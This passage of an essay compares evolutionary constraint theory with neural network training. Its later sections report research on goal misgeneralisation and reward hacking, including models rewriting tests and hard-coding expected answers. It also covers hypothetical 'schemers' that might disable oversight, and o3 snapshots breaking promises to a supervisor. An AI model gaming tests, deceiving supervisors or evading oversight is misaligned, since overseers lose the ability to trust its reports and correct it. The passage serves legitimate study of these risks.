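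Orzack and Sober searched the literature extensively and found only four studies that made both assessments, including Brockmann, Grafen and Dawkins's 1979 study of digger wasps.

How far the theory justifies ignoring genetics also depends on the scale of the question. Jon Wilkins and Godfrey-Smith argue that if biologists consider only small variations on an existing organism, populations may well be at or near local fitness peaks. But most imaginable bodies belong to no organism, and constraints often explain why. The theory may therefore help explain why a bird lays five eggs instead of four, but it does little to explain why no bird gives birth to live young.

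## Network constraints under prolonged training

Training a neural network raises a question much like the one about genes. A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. A training algorithm changes the weights step by step to improve a training signal, either by lowering a loss or by raising a reward. The resulting policy, the model's rule for choosing outputs, also depends on the network's architecture (how its units connect), its initialisation (the weights it starts with) and what it learned early on. If these influences were temporary, researchers could predict the policy of a long-trained model from the training signal alone, as behavioural ecologists predict guarding times from costs and benefits.

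The parallel claim is that if the training signal stays fixed and training continues for long enough, the policy approaches one that no available policy beats on that signal, whatever the architecture, initialisation and early learning. A policy is available if some setting of the weights produces it, so an architecture can permanently rule out some policies. The claim takes this limit as given, like the range of clutch sizes open to the imaginary bird. What the resulting policy would imply about a model's goals is a separate question.

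Comparisons between training and evolution are common. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay by an evolutionary biologist, likens gradient descent, the standard training method, to natural selection. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* argues that training a model for a particular task is closer to selective breeding. A search found no earlier application of the streetcar theory to training, so the comparison below is new and has not faced the decades of criticism that the biological argument has.

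### Matching the terms

| Evolution | Training |
|---|---|
| Phenotype | Policy |
| Genotype | Weights |
| Fitness | Training signal |
| Genetic constraint | Limits due to architecture, initialisation and early learning |
| Frequency of an allele | Probability that the policy gives an output |
| Temporary stop | Plateau on which the training signal stops improving |
| Segregation and recombination | No counterpart |

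*Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) defines the phenotype of a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, as its input-output behaviour. It treats the weights as a developing body, so a training run corresponds to one animal's growth. For the streetcar comparison, the weights fit the role of genotype better because they carry over from one training step to the next.

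The difference in the last row removes the problem that started the biological debate. Each training step begins with exactly the weights that the previous step produced, so a good policy is passed on intact and nothing like the sickle-cell equilibrium can arise. Epistasis does have a counterpart, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the others.

### What takes the place of mutation

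Hammerstein's proof needs a supply of mutants that includes one with a better phenotype than the population's average. Gradient descent has no such supply. At each step it calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

An evolutionary algorithm can train a network by mutating its weights at random and accepting or rejecting each mutation according to its effect on the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) showed that, in the limit of small mutations, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. The noise cancels when averaged over many runs.

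The equivalence covers only small mutations, but a population may need a large one to leave a temporary stop. Suppose a network has a single weight, and its loss has a shallow valley at 1 and a deeper one at −1. Gradient descent from 2 stops at 1 and stays there however long it runs, but a mutation that lowered the weight by 2 would reach the deeper valley. A network with millions of weights has many more directions in which to escape, so it may get stuck less often than this example suggests.

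In reinforcement learning, variation comes from sampling outputs from the model's own policy. A scoring rule rewards some of these outputs, and the algorithm makes the rewarded ones more probable. In supervised learning, the training data contain the right answers, so the model can learn an answer it would never have produced.

Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, came close to a formal version of the comparison. They analysed a policy that chooses between two options with average rewards r₁ and r₂. Let x be the probability of the first option and α the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Under a variant of policy gradient called the natural policy gradient, x changes on average by

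αx(1 − x)(r₁ − r₂) + (α²/2)(1 − 2x)m

per step, where m is a positive quantity that depends on the rewards and how much they vary. They labelled the first term "selection" and the second "mutations", and called the random fluctuations around this average "random genetic drift". A larger learning rate strengthens the mutation term and the fluctuations relative to selection, much as a smaller population strengthens drift.

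Their mutation term only shifts probability between two existing options, which is short-term evolution in Eshel and Feldman's terms. A language model is in a similar position because it gives every possible text some probability, however small, so no output is strictly new to it. Whether reinforcement learning can find a better output then depends on how improbable that output is at the start and how long training lasts.

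The supply of variation also shrinks as training succeeds, because a model samples an alternative only as often as its current policy allows. Mutation, by contrast, produces new alleles at a rate that does not depend on which alleles are common. *Computational Modelling of Plasticity-Led Evolution* (2022) adds that machine learning lacks an analogue of cryptic genetic variation, which has no visible effect until a disturbance exposes it.

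### How long a better option takes to spread

Suppose that a model chooses between two answers, that the better one earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing, and that the model currently gives the better answer with probability p. Assume the training algorithm follows the expected policy gradient, meaning the average update over all the answers the model might sample, so that luck plays no part. Let a single number θ determine the probability:

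p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

The average reward is p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). So θ rises at the rate p(1 − p), and p itself rises at the rate p²(1 − p)². The time that the better answer takes to reach a probability of one half is therefore

1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p).

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at a learning rate of 0.01, one unit is 100 steps.

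| Starting probability of the better answer | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time under ordinary policy gradient | 13 | 108 | 1,013 | about 1 million |
| Time under natural policy gradient | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

For small p, the first term dominates and the time grows roughly as 1/p. A rare useful allele multiplies by the same factor every generation, but a rare useful answer has a relative growth rate proportional to its probability, so it hardly grows while it is rare. Starting from 1%, the better answer takes 51 of its 108 time units to reach 2%. Halving the advantage doubles every entry.

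The formula assumes that both answers share one adjustable number. In *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026), each answer has its own number, which changes at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage (its reward minus the current average). The times are then half as long, 54 units when starting from 1%, and still grow as 1/p.

The natural policy gradient rescales each update to account for how sensitive the policy is to its parameters, so p rises at the rate p(1 − p), as an allele's frequency does under selection. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) links the method to the replicator equation, the standard description of selection in evolutionary game theory. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes ordinary policy gradient as a "warped" version of it.

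The short times in the table's last row are misleading, however. When p is one in a million, the natural gradient is fast on average only because the one sample in a million that contains the better answer moves θ by a million units. A training run would still have to wait for that sample, much as a population waits for a useful mutation, except that more samples, rather than a larger population, shorten the wait.

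### Plateaus with more than two options

With three options, a model may first move towards the wrong one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) describes a policy whose options earn 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and start with probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The average reward is about 0.15, so both good options have large advantages. But the parameter for the second option rises more than four times as fast as the first's because the second option is five times as probable. The policy soon favours the second option, which leaves the best one with little probability and an advantage of only 0.1, and it takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second-best option. If the two good options swap starting probabilities, the policy is close to the optimum after 100 steps.

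A model that has to make several choices in a row can stall even when its starting disadvantage is not extreme. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports a simulation of a branching decision problem with 85 situations and four actions in each. In every situation, the best action started with a probability of 7% and each of the others with 31%. The policy soon came within about 0.1 of the highest possible value, then stayed on that plateau for about seven million steps before it escaped. Someone who stopped the run after a million steps could easily have mistaken the plateau for the end point. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs problems in which the wait grows exponentially, and Mei and Osband stress that this happens even when the algorithm knows the gradient exactly.

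All these policies eventually reach the optimum. Theorists have proved that they must if the policy has a separate adjustable number for every option in every situation. This is the closest policy gradient theory comes to the parallel claim, but such a policy is a table, not a neural network. In a network, the same weights influence many situations, so an update that improves one can harm another.

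Mei and Osband's method gives less weight to samples that do worse than average, particularly improbable ones. They prove that this avoids the long plateaus when each situation has its own parameters, but they also give an exact counterexample in which the method gets stuck at an inferior policy when situations share parameters. In an experiment with a small network that classified images of digits, the method still recovered from bad starts faster than ordinary policy gradient, so they regard the counterexample as a limit of the theory rather than a reason not to use the method.

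### Does the starting point stop mattering?

Sometimes many policies are optimal on the training signal. Suppose two of three options are equally good, and the policy starts with probabilities of 30% and 10% for those two and 60% for the worse one. Under the natural policy gradient, the ratio between the two good options never changes, so the policy ends at 75% and 25%. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the more probable one gains faster and ends with more than 75%. Both final policies are optimal, but the starting probabilities permanently affect which optimum the policy reaches.

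In at least one important setting, the effect of the starting point fades with training. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied classifiers that label an input by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. They assumed that some choice of weights labels every training example correctly. Many choices then do so, and the loss approaches zero as the weights grow, without ever reaching it. Only the direction of the weight vector affects the labels. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent approaches the same direction from any starting point, the one that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. The loss has no explicit term for the margin, so researchers call this an implicit bias of the algorithm.

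The bias arises because the loss on each example shrinks exponentially as its total grows. After long training, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the examples closest to the boundary, so those examples determine the direction in which the weights keep growing. After t steps the weights are roughly log t times the widest-margin vector, plus a remainder that usually stays bounded. The influence of the starting weights therefore fades only as 1/log t, while the loss falls as 1/t.

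A small example gives a sense of how slow this is. Let the only training example have features (2, 1) and a positive label, and let the weights start at (0, 5). The widest-margin direction has a second weight half as large as the first. With an exponential loss and a learning rate of 1, the ratio of the second weight to the first goes as follows:

| Steps | 1 million | 1 trillion | 10²⁴ | Limit |
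|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second weight divided by first | 1.70 | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.5 |

After a million steps, the loss is about 0.0000002, so almost no error is left to correct. At that point the classifier labels a new input with features (3, −2) as negative, but after a trillion steps it labels the same input as positive. A theorem about the end point is therefore of little use for predicting the results of any run that researchers could complete.

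The end point also depends on the algorithm. Soudry and colleagues note that coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, widens a margin that is measured differently. In the example, it ends with all its weight on the first feature. It then labels an input of (1, −3) positive, whereas gradient descent in the limit labels it negative, although both classify the training example correctly. Adaptive methods such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, have other biases. The choice of training algorithm may therefore have a permanent influence even where initialisation has only a temporary one. The result covers training one layer of weights, including a layer inside a deep network under restrictive conditions, but not training a whole deep network.

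### Networks that stop learning

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to change, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) tested this by training networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks lost the ability to learn, in some cases severely. The paper also discusses earlier findings that pretraining on other data can make networks do worse, and that early experience in reinforcement learning can harm later learning, an effect called primacy bias.

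*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found the same problem in DQN and Rainbow, two standard methods for learning to act from rewards. Changing the activation function, the rule by which each unit turns its input into an output, reduced the problem. The usual function, ReLU, outputs zero for every negative input, so a unit whose input is always negative contributes nothing and receives no gradient, and training cannot reactivate it. The replacement, CReLU, keeps both the positive and the negative part of the input, so one of them can always pass on a gradient.

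Architecture affects whether a network loses plasticity. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) argues, with theory and experiments, that deep networks without nonlinear activation functions do not lose plasticity. These networks can represent only linear relationships, so the paper looks for nonlinear networks that behave more like them. Why networks lose plasticity is still under study, and *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites explanations that include dormant units and changes in the curvature of the loss function.

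The evidence that networks lose plasticity is strongest when their tasks keep changing, a case the parallel claim excludes by fixing the training signal. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because the model learns from its own outputs, which change with its policy even if the scoring rule does not. Lenski's bacteria can still produce useful mutants after 70,000 generations, but a network that has lost plasticity resembles a population whose mutation rate has fallen, and more training time does not help it much.

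### Does longer reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

Researchers have argued over a practical version of the claim since 2025. A language model first learns to predict text, which produces the base model. Developers then often train it by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example to a mathematics problem, and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. This training clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it lets the model solve problems the base model could not, or only makes it more reliable on problems the base model could already solve.

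Researchers measure reach with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training that raises this success rate from 1% to 50% therefore greatly increases pass@1 but hardly affects pass@256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with more attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while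 the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Answers from a trained model were also highly probable under its base model, although that comparison used only two problems.

The fall in pass@256 is hard to reconcile with the idea that more training removes constraints. It resembles what happens in a population when selection eliminates rare alleles that would have been useful later. Lucky guesses probably do not explain the result, because Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes and found valid reasoning for most problems. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 during training helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large k. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained at a larger scale would eventually surpass it.

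Mingjie Liu and others reached a more optimistic conclusion in ProRL, a 2025 paper on prolonged reinforcement learning. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), ProRL argues that long enough training makes some problems solvable that the base model failed even with extensive sampling. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 survey, calls the debate unresolved and suggests that new behaviour may appear on tasks near the edge of what the base model can do. As of October, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated.

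Some newer results support both sides. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so on these problems training had only raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce. The paper also found that sustained training added a modest real gain in reasoning, much smaller than the gain from learning to format answers properly.

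### Problems on which every attempt fails

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace the limit to the algorithm. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model samples a group of answers to each problem. Each answer's reward is then adjusted by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every answer fails, every reward equals the average, so the rewards contribute nothing to the update.

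In groups of eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time yields at least one success in 7.7% of groups, and a problem it solves 0.01% of the time does so in 0.08%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a lone success count about three times as much. This shortens the time needed to learn the problem, but that time still grows as 1/p, where p is the success rate per attempt.

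Cai and colleagues got around this by adding worked solutions from outside. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers to every problem to find the problems at or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve. They briefly trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about twenty of these, then resumed reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than in the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

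The researchers supplied the useful variant themselves, as Milesi and colleagues did with the gene duplication in their mosquito cages, so the experiment does not show that training would have produced it on its own.

### Reaching hard problems through easier ones

A model may still learn an improbable solution by itself if it can learn the parts separately. Suppose that a solution needs five correct choices, each of which the model initially makes 1% of the time. If only the complete solution earns a reward, the expected policy gradient takes about two billion units of time to bring each choice to 50%. If easier problems reward each choice separately, this takes 108 units. Similarly, adaptations evolve much faster when their parts are useful alone than when the parts are useless or harmful.

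Abdulsalam and colleagues built a small artificial language to observe this. They trained a network to apply simple rewriting rules, such as replacing *dff* with *b*, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reduce a long string to a single symbol. Every step-by-step solution to the harder problems exceeded the network's output limit, so the network had to find valid shortcuts that combined several rules in one step. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

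On the two hardest levels, the pretrained network solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts. Shortcuts that combine successive rules began to spread after about 5,000 training steps and outnumbered single rules by about step 12,500. So for most of the early part of the run, anyone judging by results would have concluded that training could only strengthen what the network already did.

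Most of the training problems had solutions that fitted within the limit, and the pretrained network could solve half of the comparable test problems in 64 attempts, so GRPO had successes to reinforce from the start. A simpler method, training the network to imitate its own successful answers, improved faster at first but then levelled off. It copied every step of a successful answer, including invalid ones. GRPO also compares successes with failures on the same problem, so it discourages steps that are common in failures.

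A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. The first stage of training taught the model to remove one element at a time. Four groups of 40 circuits were too long for that method, and the model rarely solved any of them even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits in the respective groups within 16 attempts. It also correctly applied a type of shortcut that training had never required in seven of nine cases.

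Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, generated logic puzzles with proofs of a chosen depth, or number of levels, and counted the steps of reinforcement learning a model needed to reach 90% accuracy. The number of steps grew as a power of the depth, with an exponent between 1.05 for puzzles made of simple if-then rules and 2.60 for the richest logic. Doubling the depth therefore multiplied the training by between two and six. If each extra level had doubled the training, going from 10 levels to 20 would have multiplied it by about a thousand. A curriculum, which orders or selects problems by difficulty, further reduced the training needed.

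In Kaznatcheev's terms, these are easy landscapes, at least at the depths tested. The puzzles are multiple-choice, so even a guess sometimes earns a reward, and the model never faces the complete lack of reward that Cai and colleagues describe. Results may differ on real tasks with no partial success.

### What pretraining leaves behind

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining, giving some networks long runs of successive reductions and others reductions scattered among other steps. Networks pretrained on scattered reductions never reliably developed shortcuts, even in one version where reductions were about as frequent as in the pretraining of a network that did develop them. Early learning therefore determined whether reinforcement learning found the better policy within the length of the experiment. A longer run might have overcome the difference, as the parallel claim predicts,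 so the experiment does not show whether the constraint was permanent or only a long delay.

Other work on language models is consistent with this. *Select and Improve* (2026) concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends closely on what the base model has already learned. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) examines an earlier finding that random rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right, can improve reasoning in Qwen models but not in others. The proposed explanation is that a model samples its most probable answers most often, so these receive the most random rewards. Under this explanation, if the model already tends to be right on the training problems, random rewards make it right more often.

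That would be an improvement without any selection for correctness, so it is risky to infer an optimum from an observed policy. A Qwen model that improves during reinforcement learning may be approaching the best policy for its training signal, or it may only be growing more certain of what it had already learned.

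## Reward-optimal behaviour and a model's goals

Even if a training run lasted long enough to reach a policy that no available change improves, researchers would still not know the model's goal, meaning the outcome its actions keep steering towards when circumstances change.

Hammerstein's theorem leaves the same gap in biology. It concerns phenotypes under past selection, and any genotype that produces the optimal phenotype satisfies it. Suppose the imaginary bird whose best clutch is five builds a nest that holds five eggs. One allele makes females stop after five eggs, and another makes them lay until the nest is full. Both types of female raise 2.5 chicks, so selection favours neither allele, and a population at its final stop may consist of either type. If people put up nest boxes that hold seven eggs, females with the second allele lay seven and raise only 2.1 chicks.

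In training, the policy's behaviour in the situations that training covers corresponds to the phenotype. Different processes inside the network can produce the same optimal behaviour in those situations but different actions elsewhere.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) reported what they call the first experimental demonstrations of this problem. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

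Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in a new environment but earns little reward, because it acts as though it were pursuing a different reward from the one used in training. An agent that merely fell into pits would have a capability failure instead. To tell the two apart, they compare how well two explanations fit the agent's path τ through the new environment. One explanation is that the agent pursues some reward R, and the other is that it is a device with no objective. If the first fits better, they can ask which reward it is:

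P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R).

On the training levels, each path has the same probability whether the agent's goal is "reach the coin" or "go right". Someone who starts with even odds on the two goals will therefore still have even odds after watching 100,000 levels. Moving the coin makes the probabilities differ. *CoinRun* (2023) estimated that an agent that ignores the coin still picks it up in 55.5% of levels, because it is often on the way. Suppose an agent pursuing the coin would get it in 95%. One level in which the agent misses the coin then makes "go right" about nine times as likely as "reach the coin", and a second makes it about eighty times as likely.

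The 2023 follow-up trained its agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. When the coin was moved, the agent got it in 59.1% of levels, only 3.6 percentage points above the estimate for an agent that ignores it. The paper suggests that the agent had simply become better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it continued past the coin instead of seeking it out.

A very small amount of variety in training can remove the tie. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. By the figures above, an agent that always goes right misses 44.5% of the coins in those levels and so loses about 0.9% of its total reward. Without such levels it loses nothing, however long training lasts. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and others, repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost fifth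 of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Training does not always exploit a difference in reward so well. In another of the 2021 experiments, an agent searched a maze for cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner, the agent still relied on location, and it stopped only when the region was quite large. Relying on location was not reward-optimal with the smaller regions, so in this case training had also failed to reach the end state.

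In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, and in 102 trials it went to the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because nothing in training determined whether colour or shape mattered. Even within the CoinRun agent, the part of the network that chooses actions had learned to go right, while the part that predicts reward had learned to associate reward with a location.

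An agent can also learn to pursue something that was useful only as a means to reward. In a game that rewards opening chests, one agent was trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about descendants.

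*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides levels into those that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy and those that do not. In two cheese mazes, every training method did well on the non-distinguishing levels, whatever mix of levels it trained on. Results on the distinguishing levels varied with the method and the mix, and policies that did badly there could still pursue the proxy. A high training score is therefore weak evidence of which goal a policy has.

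### The behavioural selection model

In December 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which applies this reasoning to the motives of language models. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen's later restatement, starts from the "cognitive patterns" in a network that drive its actions. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others, and those that survive influence what the network does once it is deployed. The behavioural selection model is a way to work out which patterns lead to the actions in training that best preserve those patterns' influence.

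To answer, one draws the consequences of an action as a chain of causes. An action might pass a test, which earns reward, which leads training to strengthen the pattern behind the action, which gives the pattern influence in deployment, which could in turn bring about later events. Mallen finds three main kinds of motive that do as well as possible, and they differ in which part of the chain they pursue:

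| Motive | What it pursues | Why it does well in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | High reward is its aim or close to it |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that influence in deployment would serve | It treats high reward as a means |
| Kludge | A collection of proxies, such as writing the expected answers into code or flattering the user | The proxies happen to earn reward on the training tasks |

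If one behaviour earns the most reward, all three kinds of model adopt it. For example, all three cheat when a faulty test rewards cheating. In deployment, a schemer might disable the systems people use to oversee it, but a kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to pursue a strategy unlike anything in training.

Selection on behaviour cannot distinguish between motives that produce the same behaviour, so which motive a model acquires depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, the features of a network and its training that make some internal processes easier to acquire than others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, argues from simplicity. Fitness-seekers and schemers each have a single goal that applies to every task, so training may reinforce that goal more often than any one proxy in a kludge. But a schemer must also reason that high reward serves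 its long-term goal and that it should stop seeking reward when this is no longer true. If training never uses the second piece of reasoning, the model may lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

The strength of this argument depends on how much a single goal simplifies the policy. A model that seeks reward still has to work out what earns reward in each task, and that may be most of what it has to learn. If the rest of the policy is as complicated as a kludge, having a single goal doesn't make the policy much simpler. Mallen himself thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

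Fitness-seekers also come in several kinds. One might seek the total reward for an episode, which is a set of actions that share a reward. Another might seek only the return on its current action, which is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward that follows immediately, r₁ the next one, and γ a number no greater than 1 that discounts later rewards. Language models usually get one reward at the end of a task. If there is no discounting, the return on every action equals that reward, and the two motives again lead to the same behaviour. They differ in what they might do later, because an action that seeks only its own return has less reason to cooperate with other actions on a long plan.

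Redwood Research suggests "honest tests" to detect some of these motives. Developers would truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated setting and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A schemer might refuse in order to reach deployment, whereas a model that seeks reward for the current episode has little reason to refuse. The result is hard to interpret in practice. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that almost any question that touches on reward leads the model to reason at length about what the test is really for, and that one can read nearly anything into this reasoning.

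Mallen also acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection, which may be the main influence on an AI system's motives. Culture explains many human motives that selection on ancestral behaviour does not, and he expects something similar for AI systems once they can remember more and learn from one another during deployment. Even a complete account of what training favoured could then fail to explain their current motives.

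### Does reward become the goal?

The training algorithm is designed to raise reward by adjusting the model's weights, but in 2022 Alex Turner argued that the resulting policy does not, in general, aim at reward. He defined a reward optimiser as a policy that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

If someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which concern rubbish, bins and arm movements. The robot may later learn that the button causes the strengthening, but it has no established tendency to go for the button. Turner sees reward as a tool that shapes a policy, and the policy's aims need not refer to it.

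Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that seek reward, because it also selects for everything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is red, the algorithm selects just as strongly for reaching red things. If selection for reward did imply reward-seeking, the same reasoning applied to evolution would predict that people mainly want to maximise their number of descendants, and they do not.

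The dispute also affects the long-run argument. If the robot can press its own button, the policy that earns the most reward presses it all day, and a training run that removed every constraint would end with that policy. Turner thinks real training will not get that far, because the robot would first have to try pressing the button, and a robot whose goal is to tidy has little reason to. His case against reward as a goal therefore depends partly on limits to exploration that are temporary according to the parallel claim.

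*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which change a policy after it has acted. It is less convincing for a system that chooses each action by predicting which one will bring the most reward.

Language models also differ from the robot in having read a great deal about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already reason about reward, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still does not expect ordinary training alone to produce it.

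*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when training would favour reward-seeking reasoning over habits that earn reward without it. It hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough diversity lets this reasoning dominate by the end of training even if it is improbable at the start. The boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

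The policy-gradient times from the previous section suggest why. A habit with a small starting probability p takes about 1/p units of time to spread. If thinking about reward helps in N kinds of task and training strengthens it in all of them, it takes only about 1/(Np). A habit that helps in one kind of task and has starting probability s takes about 1/s, so the general habit spreads first when Np is greater than s. If the general habit starts at 0.01% and the specific habits start at 1%, N must be greater than 100. If the general habit's starting probability is ten times lower, N must be greater than 1,000. The calculation assumes that the general habit works as well as the specific ones, which may not be true of a small model.

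*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* similarly concludes that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it explores first. Rewarding an answer doesn't determine the reasoning behind it, and the paper treats this as a special case of the same effect.

The comparison with evolution may mislead here. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the measure that scores its learning. It argues that evolution illustrates this difference poorly, because people are born with few target states and acquire most of them from feedback during their lives. On this view, one person's upbringing is a better comparison for a model's training.

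### Training on rewards that models can cheat

Experiments with flawed rewards can show what models carry over from training to other situations. One such experiment, *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), uses an arithmetic puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test, and it earns reward when the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the model solved the original puzzle.

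Cheating works on every puzzle, including those a model can't solve, so the policy that earns the most reward includes some cheating unless the model can solve them all. But only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, and the other six improved at the arithmetic. Those six had probably not reached the policy that earns the most reward.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and trained them on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 cheats (about 1.2%). After reinforcement learning, two models cheated more than 96% of the time, although Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, still hardly ever cheated. When the researchers removed the cheats from the examples for one of the two, it did not learn to cheat and solved about 78%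 of the puzzles.

The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% in one model and from 3% to 38% in another. In the puzzles, models that had seen the examples mostly rewrote the test, while on HumanEval they copied expected answers into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a disposition to exploit rewards, not just one trick. Another language model judged which solutions cheated, and its agreement with human judges was moderate to substantial. The results don't establish the motive, because a kludge with a broad habit of taking shortcuts would produce the same pattern as a policy that seeks reward.

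In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to test a model's motive more directly. They changed what the model had learned about its grader, the program that scores its outputs, and measured whether its behaviour changed to match. They trained copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that tries to do what its developers intend should follow the leaders' preferences in both cases.

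The test required the model to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it could not finish its coding task without it. The researchers applied this to two snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise:

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
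|---|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot followed the grader in both conditions. When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly gave up the task, which is close to the choice in Turner's definition. But the supervisor in the scenario also wanted honesty, so the model did not choose reward alone.

A second experiment used harmless style choices, such as two ways of writing a loop in code. Over the o3 run, the model increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over those of users, company leaders and an invented European law. Its choices between the other three changed much less. The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with exploitable tests. On one style question, the average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points in the trained version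 of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the trained version and 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned.

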